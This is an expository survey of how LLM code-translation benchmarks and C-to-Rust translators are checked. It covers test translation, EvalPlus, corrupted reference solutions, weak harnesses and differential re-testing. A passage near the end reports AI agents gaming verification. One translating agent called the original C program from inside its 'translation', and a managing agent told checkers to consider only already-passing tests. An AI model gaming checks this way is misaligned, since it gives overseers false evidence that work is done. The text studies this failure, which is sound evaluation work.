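Tests for real software rarely fit into a record of inputs and outputs. They create objects, call several methods and check the program's state along the way, so they must be translated as code. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI agents to translate whole projects together with their tests. The paper compares 1,484 translated tests with the originals, of which 1,181 were translated from Java to Python, 229 from Go to Rust and 74 from Python to JavaScript.

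An assertion is a line in a test that checks one condition, such as whether two values are equal. The comparison covered the number, expected values and kinds of assertion:

| What they compared | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| Number of assertions in a test | 1,473 of 1,484 tests (99.3%) |
| Expected values in equality assertions | 1,891 of 1,891 (100%) |
| Kind of assertion: equal | 98.5% |
| Kind of assertion: true | 95.2% |
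| Kind of assertion: false | 90.5% |
| Kind of assertion: others, such as null or an expected error | 95.4% |

The four percentages for kinds of assertion are averages over projects, so a small project counts as much as a large one.

All 11 tests with a different number of assertions came from two Java projects. Ibrahimzada and colleagues attribute the differences to the model hallucinating in tests with a very large number of assertions, sometimes 50 or more.

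Judging by the explanation given for them, the mismatches in kind are mostly harmless. For example, Java's `assertFalse(list.isEmpty())` became `assert len(list) > 0` in Python. The Java line asserts that a condition is false and the Python line asserts that a different condition is true, but both check that the list isn't empty.

A perfect match doesn't prove that a test is right, either. Suppose a Java test checks that a function finds 3 fields in `"a,b,c"`, and the translated test checks for 3 fields in `"a;b;c"`. The number of assertions, their kind and the expected value all match, but the input has changed.

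Human review rated the translated tests lower than these figures suggest. Ibrahimzada and colleagues had two language models assess 174 of the tests and two people check the assessments. They put the tests' accuracy at 88%, so about 21 of the 174 had errors. The two people agreed 96.7% of the time, but both worked from the same assessments, which may have made agreement more likely.

The agents' translated code passed 98.1% of the tests that the agents had also translated. It passed 93.1% (1,381 of 1,484) of the tests that people had validated for the same projects. One explanation is that the same agent translated the code and the tests, so it could make the same mistake in both. But the validated tests also contained errors. In a project for reading and writing tables, a Java test passes two pieces of text to a method, while the validated Python version passes a list, so a correct translation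 of the method fails the Python test. The translated code failed 57 of that project's validated tests and none of the tests the agents had translated. Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't report how many of these failures came from errors in the tests.

An accurately translated test also leaves unchecked whatever the original test did. For example, one Go project splits people's names into parts. One of its tests calls the `Parse` function on "I am a Popsicle" and checks only that the program doesn't crash. A Rust translation of `Parse` passed the same test even though it got the full name wrong. Comparing its output with the Go function's revealed the mistake.

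## EvalPlus-X and TransCoder-Uni: what stronger tests and cleaning found in existing benchmarks

Comparing a program's outputs with those of the original can also strengthen a whole benchmark. Benchmark builders can run the reference solutions on new inputs and store the outputs as extra tests, an idea Athiwaratkun and colleagues had left for future work. Those solutions can contain mistakes, so builders who try this usually have to repair some of them too.

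Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did both for HumanEval in Python. They raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 average includes four problems that HumanEval tests on about 100 random inputs each. Their software is called EvalPlus, and later papers often use that name for the tests too.

### How EvalPlus produces its tests

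EvalPlus builds the tests for a problem in four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some existing inputs and a request for difficult new ones. Three prompts of this kind produce about 30 inputs.
2. A program makes random changes to these inputs, depending on their type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, for example, and removes, repeats or changes items in a list. It can then change the results again, and it adds about 1,000 inputs in this way.
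3. Assertions such as `assert n > 0` filter out invalid inputs. Liu and colleagues wrote these "contracts" by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.
4. The reference solution runs on the remaining inputs, and its outputs become the expected outputs.

The contracts are useful for translation because they put part of the domain $D$ in writing.

Because step 4 depends on the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all of them and compared the new versions with the originals. They found faults in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow.

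One of the ten checks whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, it rejects a date under this condition:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for the 31st of any month, and the function rejects 31 December 1999. HumanEval's own tests don't reveal the mistake.

A literal Java translation also rejects that date, because Java applies `&&` before `||`. The translation fails the EvalPlus tests even though it is faithful to the original solution. A translation benchmark that uses those tests must therefore also use the corrected source programs.

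### A measurement of false passes

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on the old and new tests. The new tests include the old ones, so the drop in a model's score gives the number of wrong programs that HumanEval had accepted. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems out of 164. Its last column estimates $a$, the share of wrong programs that pass the old tests, by counting a program as wrong if it fails any test.

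| Model | Passed old tests | Passed all tests | Failed only new tests | Estimated $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 | 20/39 = 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 | 16/60 = 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 120 | 106 | 14 | 14/58 = 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 | 110 | 7 | 7/54 = 13% |
| CodeGen 16B | 54 | 44 | 10 | 10/120 = 8% |
| StarCoder 15B | 56 | 48 | 8 | 8/116 = 7% |

The estimates support the suspicion that $a$ rises as models improve. About half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests, compared with less than a tenth of CodeGen's. But $a$ also differs between models of similar strength, which can reverse their ranking. ChatGPT solved three more problems than Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but six fewer when the added tests were included.

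These figures are for writing Python from a description, where a program counts as wrong if it disagrees with the corrected reference solution. Values for translation could differ. The true values of $a$ in this experiment are probably somewhat higher, because even 764 tests may miss some faults.

Manual review found fewer wrong solutions than the new tests did. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, checked solutions from six models by hand and found 19 that were wrong although they had passed HumanEval's tests. Liu and colleagues tested the same six models, and their new tests rejected 60 of the 419 solutions that had passed the original tests. The two teams ran the models separately, so the solutions may not be identical, and Wang and colleagues' check was only a preliminary step. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely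 on peer review alone, the method used for PolyHumanEval, to find errors that a small test suite misses.

### The same tests in C++, Java and JavaScript

EvalPlus covers only Python. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* describes EvalPlus-X, which has the same tests in C++, Java and JavaScript. Three researchers converted the tests, each taking one language. They also changed 30 to 50 of HumanEval-X's handwritten solutions in each language (18–30% of the problems), and kept a changed solution only if it passed all the converted tests.

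Even if HumanEval-X had inherited all 18 of the faults in Python, at least 12 of the changes in each language would have another cause. The paper doesn't sort the changes by cause. Some solutions were too slow for the new inputs, and one printed example timed out. Others probably followed their own language's conventions. For example, a Java solution to `rounded_avg` that rounds halves up can't pass tests that expect Python's outputs.

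Tao and colleagues had complained, without giving an example, that handwritten benchmarks of this kind don't ensure equivalent solutions. The number of changes suggests that they were right about HumanEval-X, although some changes may only have made a solution faster.

The paper also shows a model-written Java program that passes the old tests and fails the new ones. The problem, `unique`, asks for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The program puts the numbers into a `HashSet`, which removes duplicates, then copies the set into a list without sorting it.

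| Input | Correct? | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| `[5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123]` | Yes | `[0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]` |
| The integers from -1 down to -6, with -3 and -4 repeated | No | `[-1, -2, -3, -4, -5, -6]` |

The second output should start with -6 and end with -1. The first output is sorted by luck. A small `HashSet` has 16 numbered slots and puts each small non-negative integer in the slot numbered by its remainder after division by 16. Reading the slots in order gives 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and then 123, whose remainder is 11. Negative numbers come out in the wrong order, and so do some positive ones. For `[5, 16]`, the program returns `[16, 5]` because 16 goes into slot 0.

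Liu and colleagues print a Python program with nearly the same fault. It should return the sorted common elements of two lists, but it turns the sorted result into a set again at the end. A small set in the usual version of Python has 8 slots instead of 16, so a different input reveals the mistake:

| Numbers in the set | Order in Python | Order in Java |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
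| 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 | 1, 6, 8 |
| 5, 16 | 16, 5 | 16, 5 |

HumanEval's inputs resemble the first row and do not expose the fault. EvalPlus's input `[6, 8, 1]` exposes it in Python, but a literal Java translation of the faulty program would pass the same test. This case counts against Yuki and colleagues' argument that a converted test is as trustworthy as the Python original.

The Java program for `unique` also wrongly changes the caller's list, adding 1 to the first occurrence of each value as it goes through. A test that compares only the returned list can't detect this, however many inputs it uses.

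The stronger tests in EvalPlus-X lowered scores surprisingly little. The 7-billion-parameter model Magicoder fell from 65% to 63% in Java, from 57% to 55% in C++ and from 53% to 51% in JavaScript. By comparison, ChatGPT had earlier lost almost ten points in Python.

I would be wrong to read this as evidence that HumanEval-X's old tests were nearly sufficient, though.

The two strongest models lost exactly two points in each of the three languages, which the paper doesn't explain. One weaker model's Java score rose from 13% to 14%. Adding new tests to the old ones can't raise the score of the same programs, so something besides the number of tests must have changed.

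### Inputs that don't survive the conversion

The EvalPlus-X team left out inputs that the target language couldn't represent, such as lists that mix numbers and text, or very large integers:

| Language | Average tests per problem | Median | Fall in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 764.1 | 982.5 | – |
| Java | 748.48 | 980 | 2.0% |
| C++ | 722.56 | 973.5 | 5.4% |
| JavaScript | 709.99 | 972 | 7.1% |

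The team expects the small losses to have no material effect on the benchmark. But the medians fell by only about 1% or less, which suggests that a minority of problems lost many of their tests. The exclusions also remove inputs on which the languages differ, rather than a random sample, and an equivalence check needs those inputs most.

HumanEval's `special_factorial`, the product 1!·2!·…·n!, shows what such an exclusion does. The largest n with an exact result depends on the type of number:

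| Type of number | Largest n with an exact result |
|---|---|
| 32-bit integer | 6 |
| 64-bit integer | 8 |
| JavaScript's ordinary number | 9 |
| Python's integer, Java's `BigInteger`, JavaScript's `BigInt` | No fixed limit |

JavaScript's ordinary numbers have 53 significant binary digits. The result for 9 fits exactly because it is divisible by 2³⁰, but JavaScript has to round the result for 10.

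EvalPlus changes integers in steps of 1, so two steps can take it from 7, the largest value in HumanEval's tests, to 9. Its tests may therefore include inputs whose results overflow in Java. If the Java signature returns a 64-bit `long`, no function body can pass such a test, so it makes sense to drop it. But the limit comes from the chosen signature, since Java also has `BigInteger`.

Dropping the test changes what a pass means. A Java program that uses `long` is equivalent to the Python program for n up to 8, but not for all positive n. If builders drop only the inputs that fail in each language, the JavaScript tests include n = 9 and the Java tests don't, so the two scores cover different inputs. Applying a contract such as `assert n <= 8` to every language would make the restriction visible and keep the versions comparable.

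*TREAT* ran the EvalPlus tests on PolyHumanEval's Java solutions to find which tests to drop. It doesn't report how many it removed or whether it corrected any solutions.

A failed run doesn't show whether the test or the solution is at fault. Suppose the Java solution to the problem about odd elements used `% 2 == 1` and so skipped negative odd numbers. A test with `[-3]` would fail, and the solution would need fixing. The right fix for overflow is less clear, because the builders could either restrict the input domain or switch to a larger type.

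GPT-5's results show that the remaining tests can be passed for nearly every problem. It scored 99.6% from Java to Python, averaged over three prompts per problem. That is two failures in 492 attempts, so it solved every problem with at least one prompt. From Python to Java it scored 98.4%, or about eight failures, so at most two problems failed with all three prompts. The stronger tests left little room to distinguish good models, since 22 of the 26 models averaged above 90% over both directions.

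### Cleaning TransCoder's test set

TransCoder's test set contains 948 functions in Python, Java and C++, taken from GeeksforGeeks, a website with programming problems and solutions. Its results are reliable only if the three versions of each function behave the same way.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models*, found that they often didn't. In early experiments, many of GPT-3.5's apparent failures came from faulty tests or from inconsistent versions of a function. Four of the researchers therefore went through the 568 functions that had tests in at least one language, and two people cross-checked the corrections. They found 252 errors:

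| Language | Functions with tests | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 464 | 132 |
| Java | 482 | 58 |
| C++ | 467 | 62 |

The errors included logic that differed between versions, programs that crashed or didn't compile, and faulty tests. The paper reports the number of each kind only in its online supplement. Fan and colleagues call the cleaned set TransCoder-Uni.

Even after cleaning, some functions in TransCoder-Uni lack tests in some languages. GPT-3.5's computational accuracy from C++ to Python, 87.07%, equals 404 out of 464, the number of functions with Python tests. Its scores in three other directions are also consistent with counting only the functions that have tests. A score on TransCoder-Uni's "568 functions" therefore covers at most 482 of them.

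Yang and colleagues publish results only for the cleaned data, so the effect of cleaning on scores is unknown. Removing false failures should raise scores. Yet TransCoder scored 49.8% on C++ to Java translation in their experiments, compared with 60.9% in the original paper, so other differences in the set-up must also affect the scores.

Two later results on the same cleaned data show how large such differences can be. Both teams tested TransCoder-ST, an improved version of TransCoder, and slightly different versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives computational accuracy in per cent:

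| Direction | TransCoder-ST, Yang and colleagues | TransCoder-ST, Fan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 64.7 | 71.0 | 82.2 | 91.7 |
| Java to C++ | 49.7 | 85.0 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| C++ to Python | 46.3 | 62.9 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Python to C++ | 47.9 | 62.1 | 89.5 | 90.3 |

TransCoder-ST's score from Java to C++ differs by 35 points between the two papers. Neither explains the gap, but differences in how they treated the model's output may account for part of the gap in GPT-3.5's scores from C++ to Java. Yang and colleagues examined 70 of these GPT-3.5 failures and found that 21 came only from extra `import` lines or a surrounding class, which a simple script could have removed. Isolating the effect of cleaning would require scoring the same translations with the old and new versions of the test set.

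Even a corrected reference solution may be equivalent only on part of the domain. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is the C++ expression `(b/m-1)*(b/m)/2`, in which C++ discards the fraction after each division. GPT-3.5 kept `/` in Python, which doesn't discard it. The reference solution uses `//`, which rounds down:

| b | m | C++ | Python with `/` | Python with `//` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
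| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1.875 | 1 |
| -10 | 4 | 3 | 4.375 | 6 |

A test with only the first row would miss the model's mistake. The second row catches it, and the third shows that the reference solution also gives a different result from the C++ program when `b` is negative. That is harmless if `b` is a length, but the expression itself allows negative values.

### ClassEval-T and the limits of coverage

Benchmark builders often use coverage to judge whether they have enough tests. In *ClassEval-T*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest figures. Their tests run 99.7% of statements and 98.2% of branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at each condition. The team spent 360 person-hours translating 94 Python classes and their tests into Java and C++ by hand. One of the classes, for example, is a student registration system. The translators worked in pairs, in which one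 person wrote the translation and the other checked and ran it.

Xue and colleagues give the same two percentages for the original Python benchmark, so the figures may not come from separate measurements in Java and C++. Equally high coverage in all three languages still wouldn't prove that the classes are equivalent, for two reasons.

Tests can run every line of a program without revealing that it lacks code for a case it should handle. Wang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 wrote a function to convert a number to another base. The function collects digits in a loop while `x > 0`, so it returns an empty string for 0 instead of `"0"`. A single test that converts 8 to base 3 enters and exits the loop and runs every statement, so coverage is 100% even though the check for 0 is missing.

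The same line can also behave differently in two languages, as the one-line remainder function does. Xue and colleagues replaced Python's integers with `int`, which has 32 bits in Java. A test with 2 and 3 would completely cover a method that returns `width * height`, but the Java version would overflow for 50,000 and 50,000.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show how little coverage can add in practice. They cut the EvalPlus tests down to a small set that still reached every branch reached by the full set, and ran GPT-4's programs again:

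| Test suite | Tests per problem | GPT-4 programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's own tests | 9.6 | 145 |
| Reduced set with the same branch coverage as all tests | 11.3 | 141 |
| All EvalPlus tests | 764.1 | 125 |

The reduced set caught only 4 of the 20 wrong programs that HumanEval had accepted. A set chosen to catch planted bugs caught 9. The best single criterion was to keep tests that had caught other models' wrong programs. These tests caught 16 of the 20, with an average of 13.8 tests per problem. Builders of a translation benchmark could likewise keep tests that catch models' failed translations, because those contain real translation mistakes.

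## Eleven C-to-Rust translators re-tested against the original programs

The most direct measurements of how often a translation passes its check but is still wrong come from C-to-Rust translation. C allows a program to misuse memory in ways that attackers exploit, and Rust's compiler rejects most such code, so many groups have built systems that translate existing C programs into Rust. Like a benchmark, each system has an automatic check that determines which translations count as successes, and some of the systems' translations that passed have been published.

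*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 systems that use a language model to write or repair the Rust. Eleven of them release both the original C and their own Rust in a form that runs. Hassnain re-tested all eleven and found defective translations in every release.

He found 160 defects in 126 translations. Ninety-three are wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. Twelve come from Rust code that departs from the C to match a bug fix or a stored answer, and the last one involves shifting a negative number to the right.

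The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 with a plain error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the two programs on an input where their results differ.

| System | Its own check | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Random inputs and a model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | Random inputs | 286 | 6 | 0 |
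| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | Example tests and random inputs | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | Functional tests and a comparison of logs | 94 | 14 | 1 (13 have no verdict) |
| SACTOR | Tests of whole programs | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | Tests of whole programs | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RustAssure | Symbolic testing | 4 | 1 | No verdict |
| Syzygy | Equivalence tests | 1 | 1 | No verdict |
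| PtrTrans | Unit tests | 1 | 1 | No verdict |

About 13% of the re-tested translations were defective, but that isn't an average error rate for C-to-Rust translators, because the translations vary widely in size. Short functions from VERT and FLOURINE make up 60% of them, while a single translation may be a whole compression program.

The table gives a rough estimate of $a$, the share of non-equivalent translations that pass anyway, for the three systems that released both accepted and rejected translations. It is 26/36 (72%) for ACTOR, 1/9 (11%) for AdaTrans and 0/6 for FLOURINE. These estimates cover only the defects the re-test found. ACTOR's figure also depends on which inputs count as valid, because 14 of those 26 translations differ from the C only in how they read numbers. For example, Rust's usual function for reading an integer rejects `" 12"` because of the leading space, while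 C's functions skip the space.

### How the re-test works

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect output for a given input. Differential testing avoids the difficulty when a second program should behave in the same way. Hassnain's version has five steps:

1. **Use the original C as the judge.** As in any translation task, its results count as correct.
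2. **Generate inputs.** Fixed scripts choose them, without a language model. Integers take the ends of their range, powers of two, the numbers next to those, and some values in between. Command-line programs run with single options and pairs of options, on files that include an empty one and a binary one.
3. **Run both programs and compare every output.** This includes return values, printed text, exit codes and any files the program writes. In four systems, floating-point results may differ by a small tolerance.
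4. **Discard differences on inputs where the C program has no defined behaviour.** This step needs several checks of its own.
5. **Group the remaining differences by cause.** A defect is one faulty mechanism in the Rust code, however many inputs it affects. In RustAssure's translation of a library that reads tables, 12 of 360 runs differed from the C, but they all had the same cause, so they count as one defect.

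Comparing values across languages requires a shared notation. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes earlier work that converts C and Rust values to JSON. Hassnain could often compare printed text or call both programs the same way.

The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Syzygy reports that its translation of the Zopfli compressor passed a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. On an empty input, however, the C program writes a final block and the Rust program writes nothing. Testing more inputs in that length range would never reveal this difference. Programs can also differ only at rare values within a range. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a Fortran example in which the original rounding function and its Python translation agree at 1.5 but differ at 2.5.

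Comparing every output matters too. Three of the accepted translations passed even though the check had run an exposing input:

- SACTOR's translation of a poker program failed its own test, which printed the failure but ended with the exit code for success. The check read only the exit code.
- C2SaferRust's translation of `head`, which prints the start of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of the file used in its test. The test sent the output to a special file that refuses all data, then looked only at the exit status and the error message.
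- RustMap's translation of the compressor bzip2 produced damaged files. The check repaired them with a recovery tool before comparing the contents.

### Why undefined behaviour has to be excluded

The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. One such operation is adding 1 to the largest signed integer, which is 2,147,483,647 for a 32-bit `int`. If a C function returns `x + 1 > x` and `x` has that value, one build may compute the sum, which wraps around to -2,147,483,648, and return false. Another may assume that the sum can't overflow and replace the comparison with true. The standard allows both results, so neither can serve as the correct answer for a Rust translation.

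C does define unsigned integer overflow, and the result wraps around. One of FLOURINE's functions multiplies unsigned numbers. On some inputs the C returns a wrapped product but the Rust panics (stops with an error), which counts as a defect.

Hassnain counts a difference only if the C program passes three checks on the same input. With both main C compilers, it must run without errors from sanitizers, which are compiler tools that report misused memory and undefined operations. It must give identical results at three levels of optimisation, which can expose a program that reads memory it never set. Its results also can't depend on whether the type `char` is signed, a choice that C leaves to the compiler.

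The comparison between optimisation levels also gives some protection against compiler faults. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers on random programs for three years and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid input.

The exclusions make the count conservative. C2SaferRust's translation of `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, crashes where the C program works, and this would be a problem for anyone who replaced the C program with the Rust one. Hassnain didn't count the crash because the C program adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which is technically undefined behavior.

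He also excluded inputs that violate a condition stated in the original's name, comments or documentation. This amounts to specifying the domain $D$ for each program. He removed 20 of the 180 candidate defects, leaving 160. Of those removed, fifteen were excluded by the rules about undefined behaviour, stated conditions and similar cases, four were hangs or build failures, and one had no cause he could confirm.

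### The hexagonal number that agrees at 0 and 1

One of the C functions given to VERT computes the $n$th hexagonal number, $n(2n-1)$. The Rust translation adds up the first $n$ odd numbers instead, which gives $n^2$:

| n | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 28 | 16 |

The formulas agree only if $n(2n-1) = n^2$, which means $n = 0$ or $n = 1$. Almost any other ordinary input reveals the mistake, but VERT's records show that the translation passed two checks.

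*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) describes a careful design for those checks. The system compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and a rule-based tool turns the result into Rust. This Rust copy is unreadable but should behave like the original. A language model then writes a readable candidate translation, and VERT compares the two.

The comparison starts with random inputs, then uses a model checker called Kani. Kani represents an input by a symbol that can stand for many values at once, follows the possible paths through both programs, and checks a final assertion that their outputs are equal. In the bounded version, Kani explores each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it misses differences that appear only after more iterations.

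VERT advertises "formal guarantees of correctness" and reports that, with Claude-2, the share of programs that passed the bounded check rose from 1% to 42%.

### An assertion that no run could reach

Hassnain found that the released Kani program couldn't perform the comparison. It calls the candidate with the fixed value 12, then lets $n$ be 0 or 1 for the copy of the C program. The assertion comes after both steps, and no path reached it in any of the 21 defective translations that had passed the bounded check.

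The limit on loops is a likely reason, although Hassnain doesn't explain the mechanism. When the hexagonal function is called with 12, its loop needs twelve iterations. If Kani stops following a path after fewer iterations, every path ends inside the candidate, before the comparison. Kani then reports success because it found no violated assertion, which is true but doesn't show that the candidate matches the original.

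None of the 90 bounded passes in VERT's records reaches the assertion, even for translations in which the re-test found no defect. Those translations may be correct, but the bounded check provides no evidence that they are.

If the assertion had been reachable, the program would have compared the candidate's result for 12 with the original's result for 0 or 1, and rejected most correct translations. Giving both programs the same $n$ would have fixed that, but $n$ could only be 0 or 1, so the check would still have accepted $n^2$.

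The random testing had a different fault, which was that its command, as released, only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of 506 benchmark programs come with any. Hassnain also ran it in the mode that generates new inputs, for 30 seconds on each of the 36 defective functions that take single numbers. It reported a failure for 24 of them, but only six were real differences on inputs for which the C code's behavior is well defined. VERT's records don't show which mode its builders used for the published results. A run that generated inputs and compared the hexagonal functions at 2 or 3 would have caught the mistake.

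### A length argument that the Rust ignores

The third case is a small C library called `buffer`, which stores text and lets a program add to it. Its function `buffer_append_n` takes a piece of text and a length, and appends only that many characters:

| Call | Text appended in C | Text appended in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| `"hello"` with length 5 | `hello` | `hello` |
| `"hello"` with length 1 | `h` | `hello` |

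The Rust function takes the length argument but never uses it, and appends the whole text. The argument is named `_len`, and the leading underscore turns off the compiler's warning about unused arguments, so compiling the code did not reveal the problem.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *His2Trans*, report that their system's translations of eight open-source projects, including `buffer`, passed every test. Hassnain ran the tests again and got the same result. But the 14 tests for `buffer` weren't the library's own, and none of them calls `buffer_append_n`. The original project has a test for this function, and the Rust translation fails it.

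The His2Trans paper acknowledges that its pass rate covers only behaviour that the available tests exercise, and gives an example from another system, the coding agent Claude Code. The original C function computes a number from a string and stops at the first zero byte, which marks the end of a string in C. Claude Code's Rust version continues past that byte. The tests still passed because they couldn't call the function directly.

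The re-test found four more defects in `buffer`. In one of them, the Rust fixes a bug in the C program. Hassnain still counts it as a defect because the translations are judged against the C program, though a company moving to Rust might welcome the change.

AdaTrans has the same conflict on a larger scale. While repairing a translation, it compares the Rust program's outputs with the expected outputs recorded for each problem, but for 7 of the 100 problems the C program doesn't produce those outputs. Three of AdaTrans's nine defective translations follow the recorded outputs instead of the C program. Similarly, in HumanEval-X, a faithful Java translation of a Python program fails tests adapted to Java.

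### Measuring the harness with planted bugs

If a harness, the program that runs the C and the Rust and compares them, finds no difference, the translation may be right or the test inputs may be poor. Mutation testing helps distinguish the two by planting known bugs and counting how many the harness catches.

Hassnain started with translations that agreed with the original C programs. He planted one bug at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus or increasing a constant by one, and ran the harness again. A bug counted as caught only if it caused a wrong output or a crash on an input for which the C program's behavior is well defined.

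The hexagonal function shows how this works and where it can mislead. Suppose a harness tries only $n = 0$ and $n = 1$:

| Program | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 3 | Caught with 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: `n * (2*n - 1)` | 0 | 1 | 15 | – |
| Planted: `n * (2*n + 1)` | 0 | 3 | 21 | Yes |
| Planted: `n * (3*n - 1)` | 0 | 2 | 24 | Yes |
| Planted: `n * (2*n - 2)` | 0 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| The model's mistake: $n^2$ | 0 | 1 | 9 | No |

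The harness catches all three planted bugs but misses the language model's actual mistake. A high score on planted bugs therefore doesn't guarantee that a harness will catch models' mistakes, which can look nothing like a changed symbol. A low score is clearer evidence of weakness, though even a perfect harness may score below 100% because some planted changes don't affect any output.

Hassnain's harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of the planted bugs:

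| System | Planted bugs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| C2SaferRust | 1,892 | 20% |
| ACTOR | 393 | At least 42% |
| His2Trans | 113 | 53% |
| SACTOR | 109 | At most 63% |
| AdaTrans | 410 | At least 75% |
| FLOURINE | 632 | 88% |
| PtrTrans | 64 | 91% |

For VERT, the harnesses caught at least 78% of the bugs in functions on single integers and 60% in functions on arrays.

The harness for C2SaferRust did badly because its four programs are large and have many options. Of the bugs the harness missed, 935 weren't shown to be harmless, and 619 of these were in code that no test input ran.

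The harness that found nine defects in C2SaferRust's programs catches only 20% of planted bugs, so the programs probably contain more. If real defects were as hard to catch as planted ones, there would be about 45, but the table above shows why that assumption is doubtful, so 45 isn't a reliable estimate.

It also means the systems can't be ranked by their defect counts. C2SaferRust has nine defects with a 20% harness, and PtrTrans has one with a 91% harness. PtrTrans also published its Rust code for only one of 16 projects.

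### Translations tested on withheld tests

Most of these systems have a repair loop, in which the language model receives the reason its translation failed and tries again. The final version tends to pass the inputs used in the loop, even if it is wrong on others, so tests withheld from the loop are a better measure. In Hassnain's survey, 25 of the 34 systems run inputs in their repair loop, and only six report results on inputs the loop didn't use, two of them for just part of their data.

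*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) uses withheld tests on much larger programs. Its system, Reboot, uses AI agents to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Reboot first removes features from the C program until it can do little more than print a message. The agents translate this small version, then restore the features step by step, running tests at each step.

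All six translations passed every test that the agents had used. On the withheld tests, they passed between 62% and 92%:

| Interpreter | Language it runs | Lines of C | Provided tests | Withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | Wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) |
| awk | Awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) |
| gnu-bc | A calculator language | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) |
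| mujs | JavaScript | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) |
| picoc | Part of C | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) |
| pocketpy | Part of Python | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) |

These percentages are shares of tests, not of programs. A benchmark such as HumanEval accepts a program only if it passes every test, and by that standard all six translations would fail. But the 276 failed tests may have far fewer causes, because one missing feature can make dozens of tests fail. Unlike Hassnain, the study doesn't group its failures by cause.

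A comparison with a simpler version of Reboot shows how little a perfect score on the provided tests can mean. The simpler version translated the JavaScript interpreter in one go, without removing features first. Both translations passed all 187 provided tests. Wang and colleagues then ran both on 9,853 tests from the official JavaScript test collection, all of which the original C program passes:

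| Translation of mujs | Provided tests | Withheld tests | Official JavaScript tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| With features removed and restored | 100% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| In one go | 100% | 65.6% | 35.9% |

The translation made in one go needed small repairs to the test set-up before it could pass any of the withheld or official tests. Two translations with the same perfect score differed by 48 points on the official tests. The gap was only 9 points on the researchers' own withheld tests, so withholding tests isn't enough unless they are also sufficiently varied and difficult.

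Agents can also get around a check. When the simpler version tried to translate the Python interpreter, the translating agent at one point ran the original C program from inside its supposed translation. The system caught this, but differential testing alone wouldn't have, because it would have compared the C program's outputs with themselves. In a second attempt, the agent managing the work told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

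The study translated each interpreter only once, because a translation cost between $460 and $1,780, and another run might give different results. One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program on the withheld tests, writing about ten by hand and expanding them with a coding agent. The expected outputs came from the original C program, and the study describes no screening for undefined behaviour, so a few failures may not be translation errors. The scores can't be compared closely between interpreters because each has its own tests.

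### What the re-test can't establish, and what it recommends

The 11 systems were selected from 34 because they had released runnable code, so they aren't a random sample. Their builders may be more or less careful than the others. Several released only part of their work. For instance, SACTOR's main translations aren't public, and only two of RustAssure's 151 functions could run alone. Some of the translations come from old models, such as Claude-2, so current systems may make fewer mistakes.

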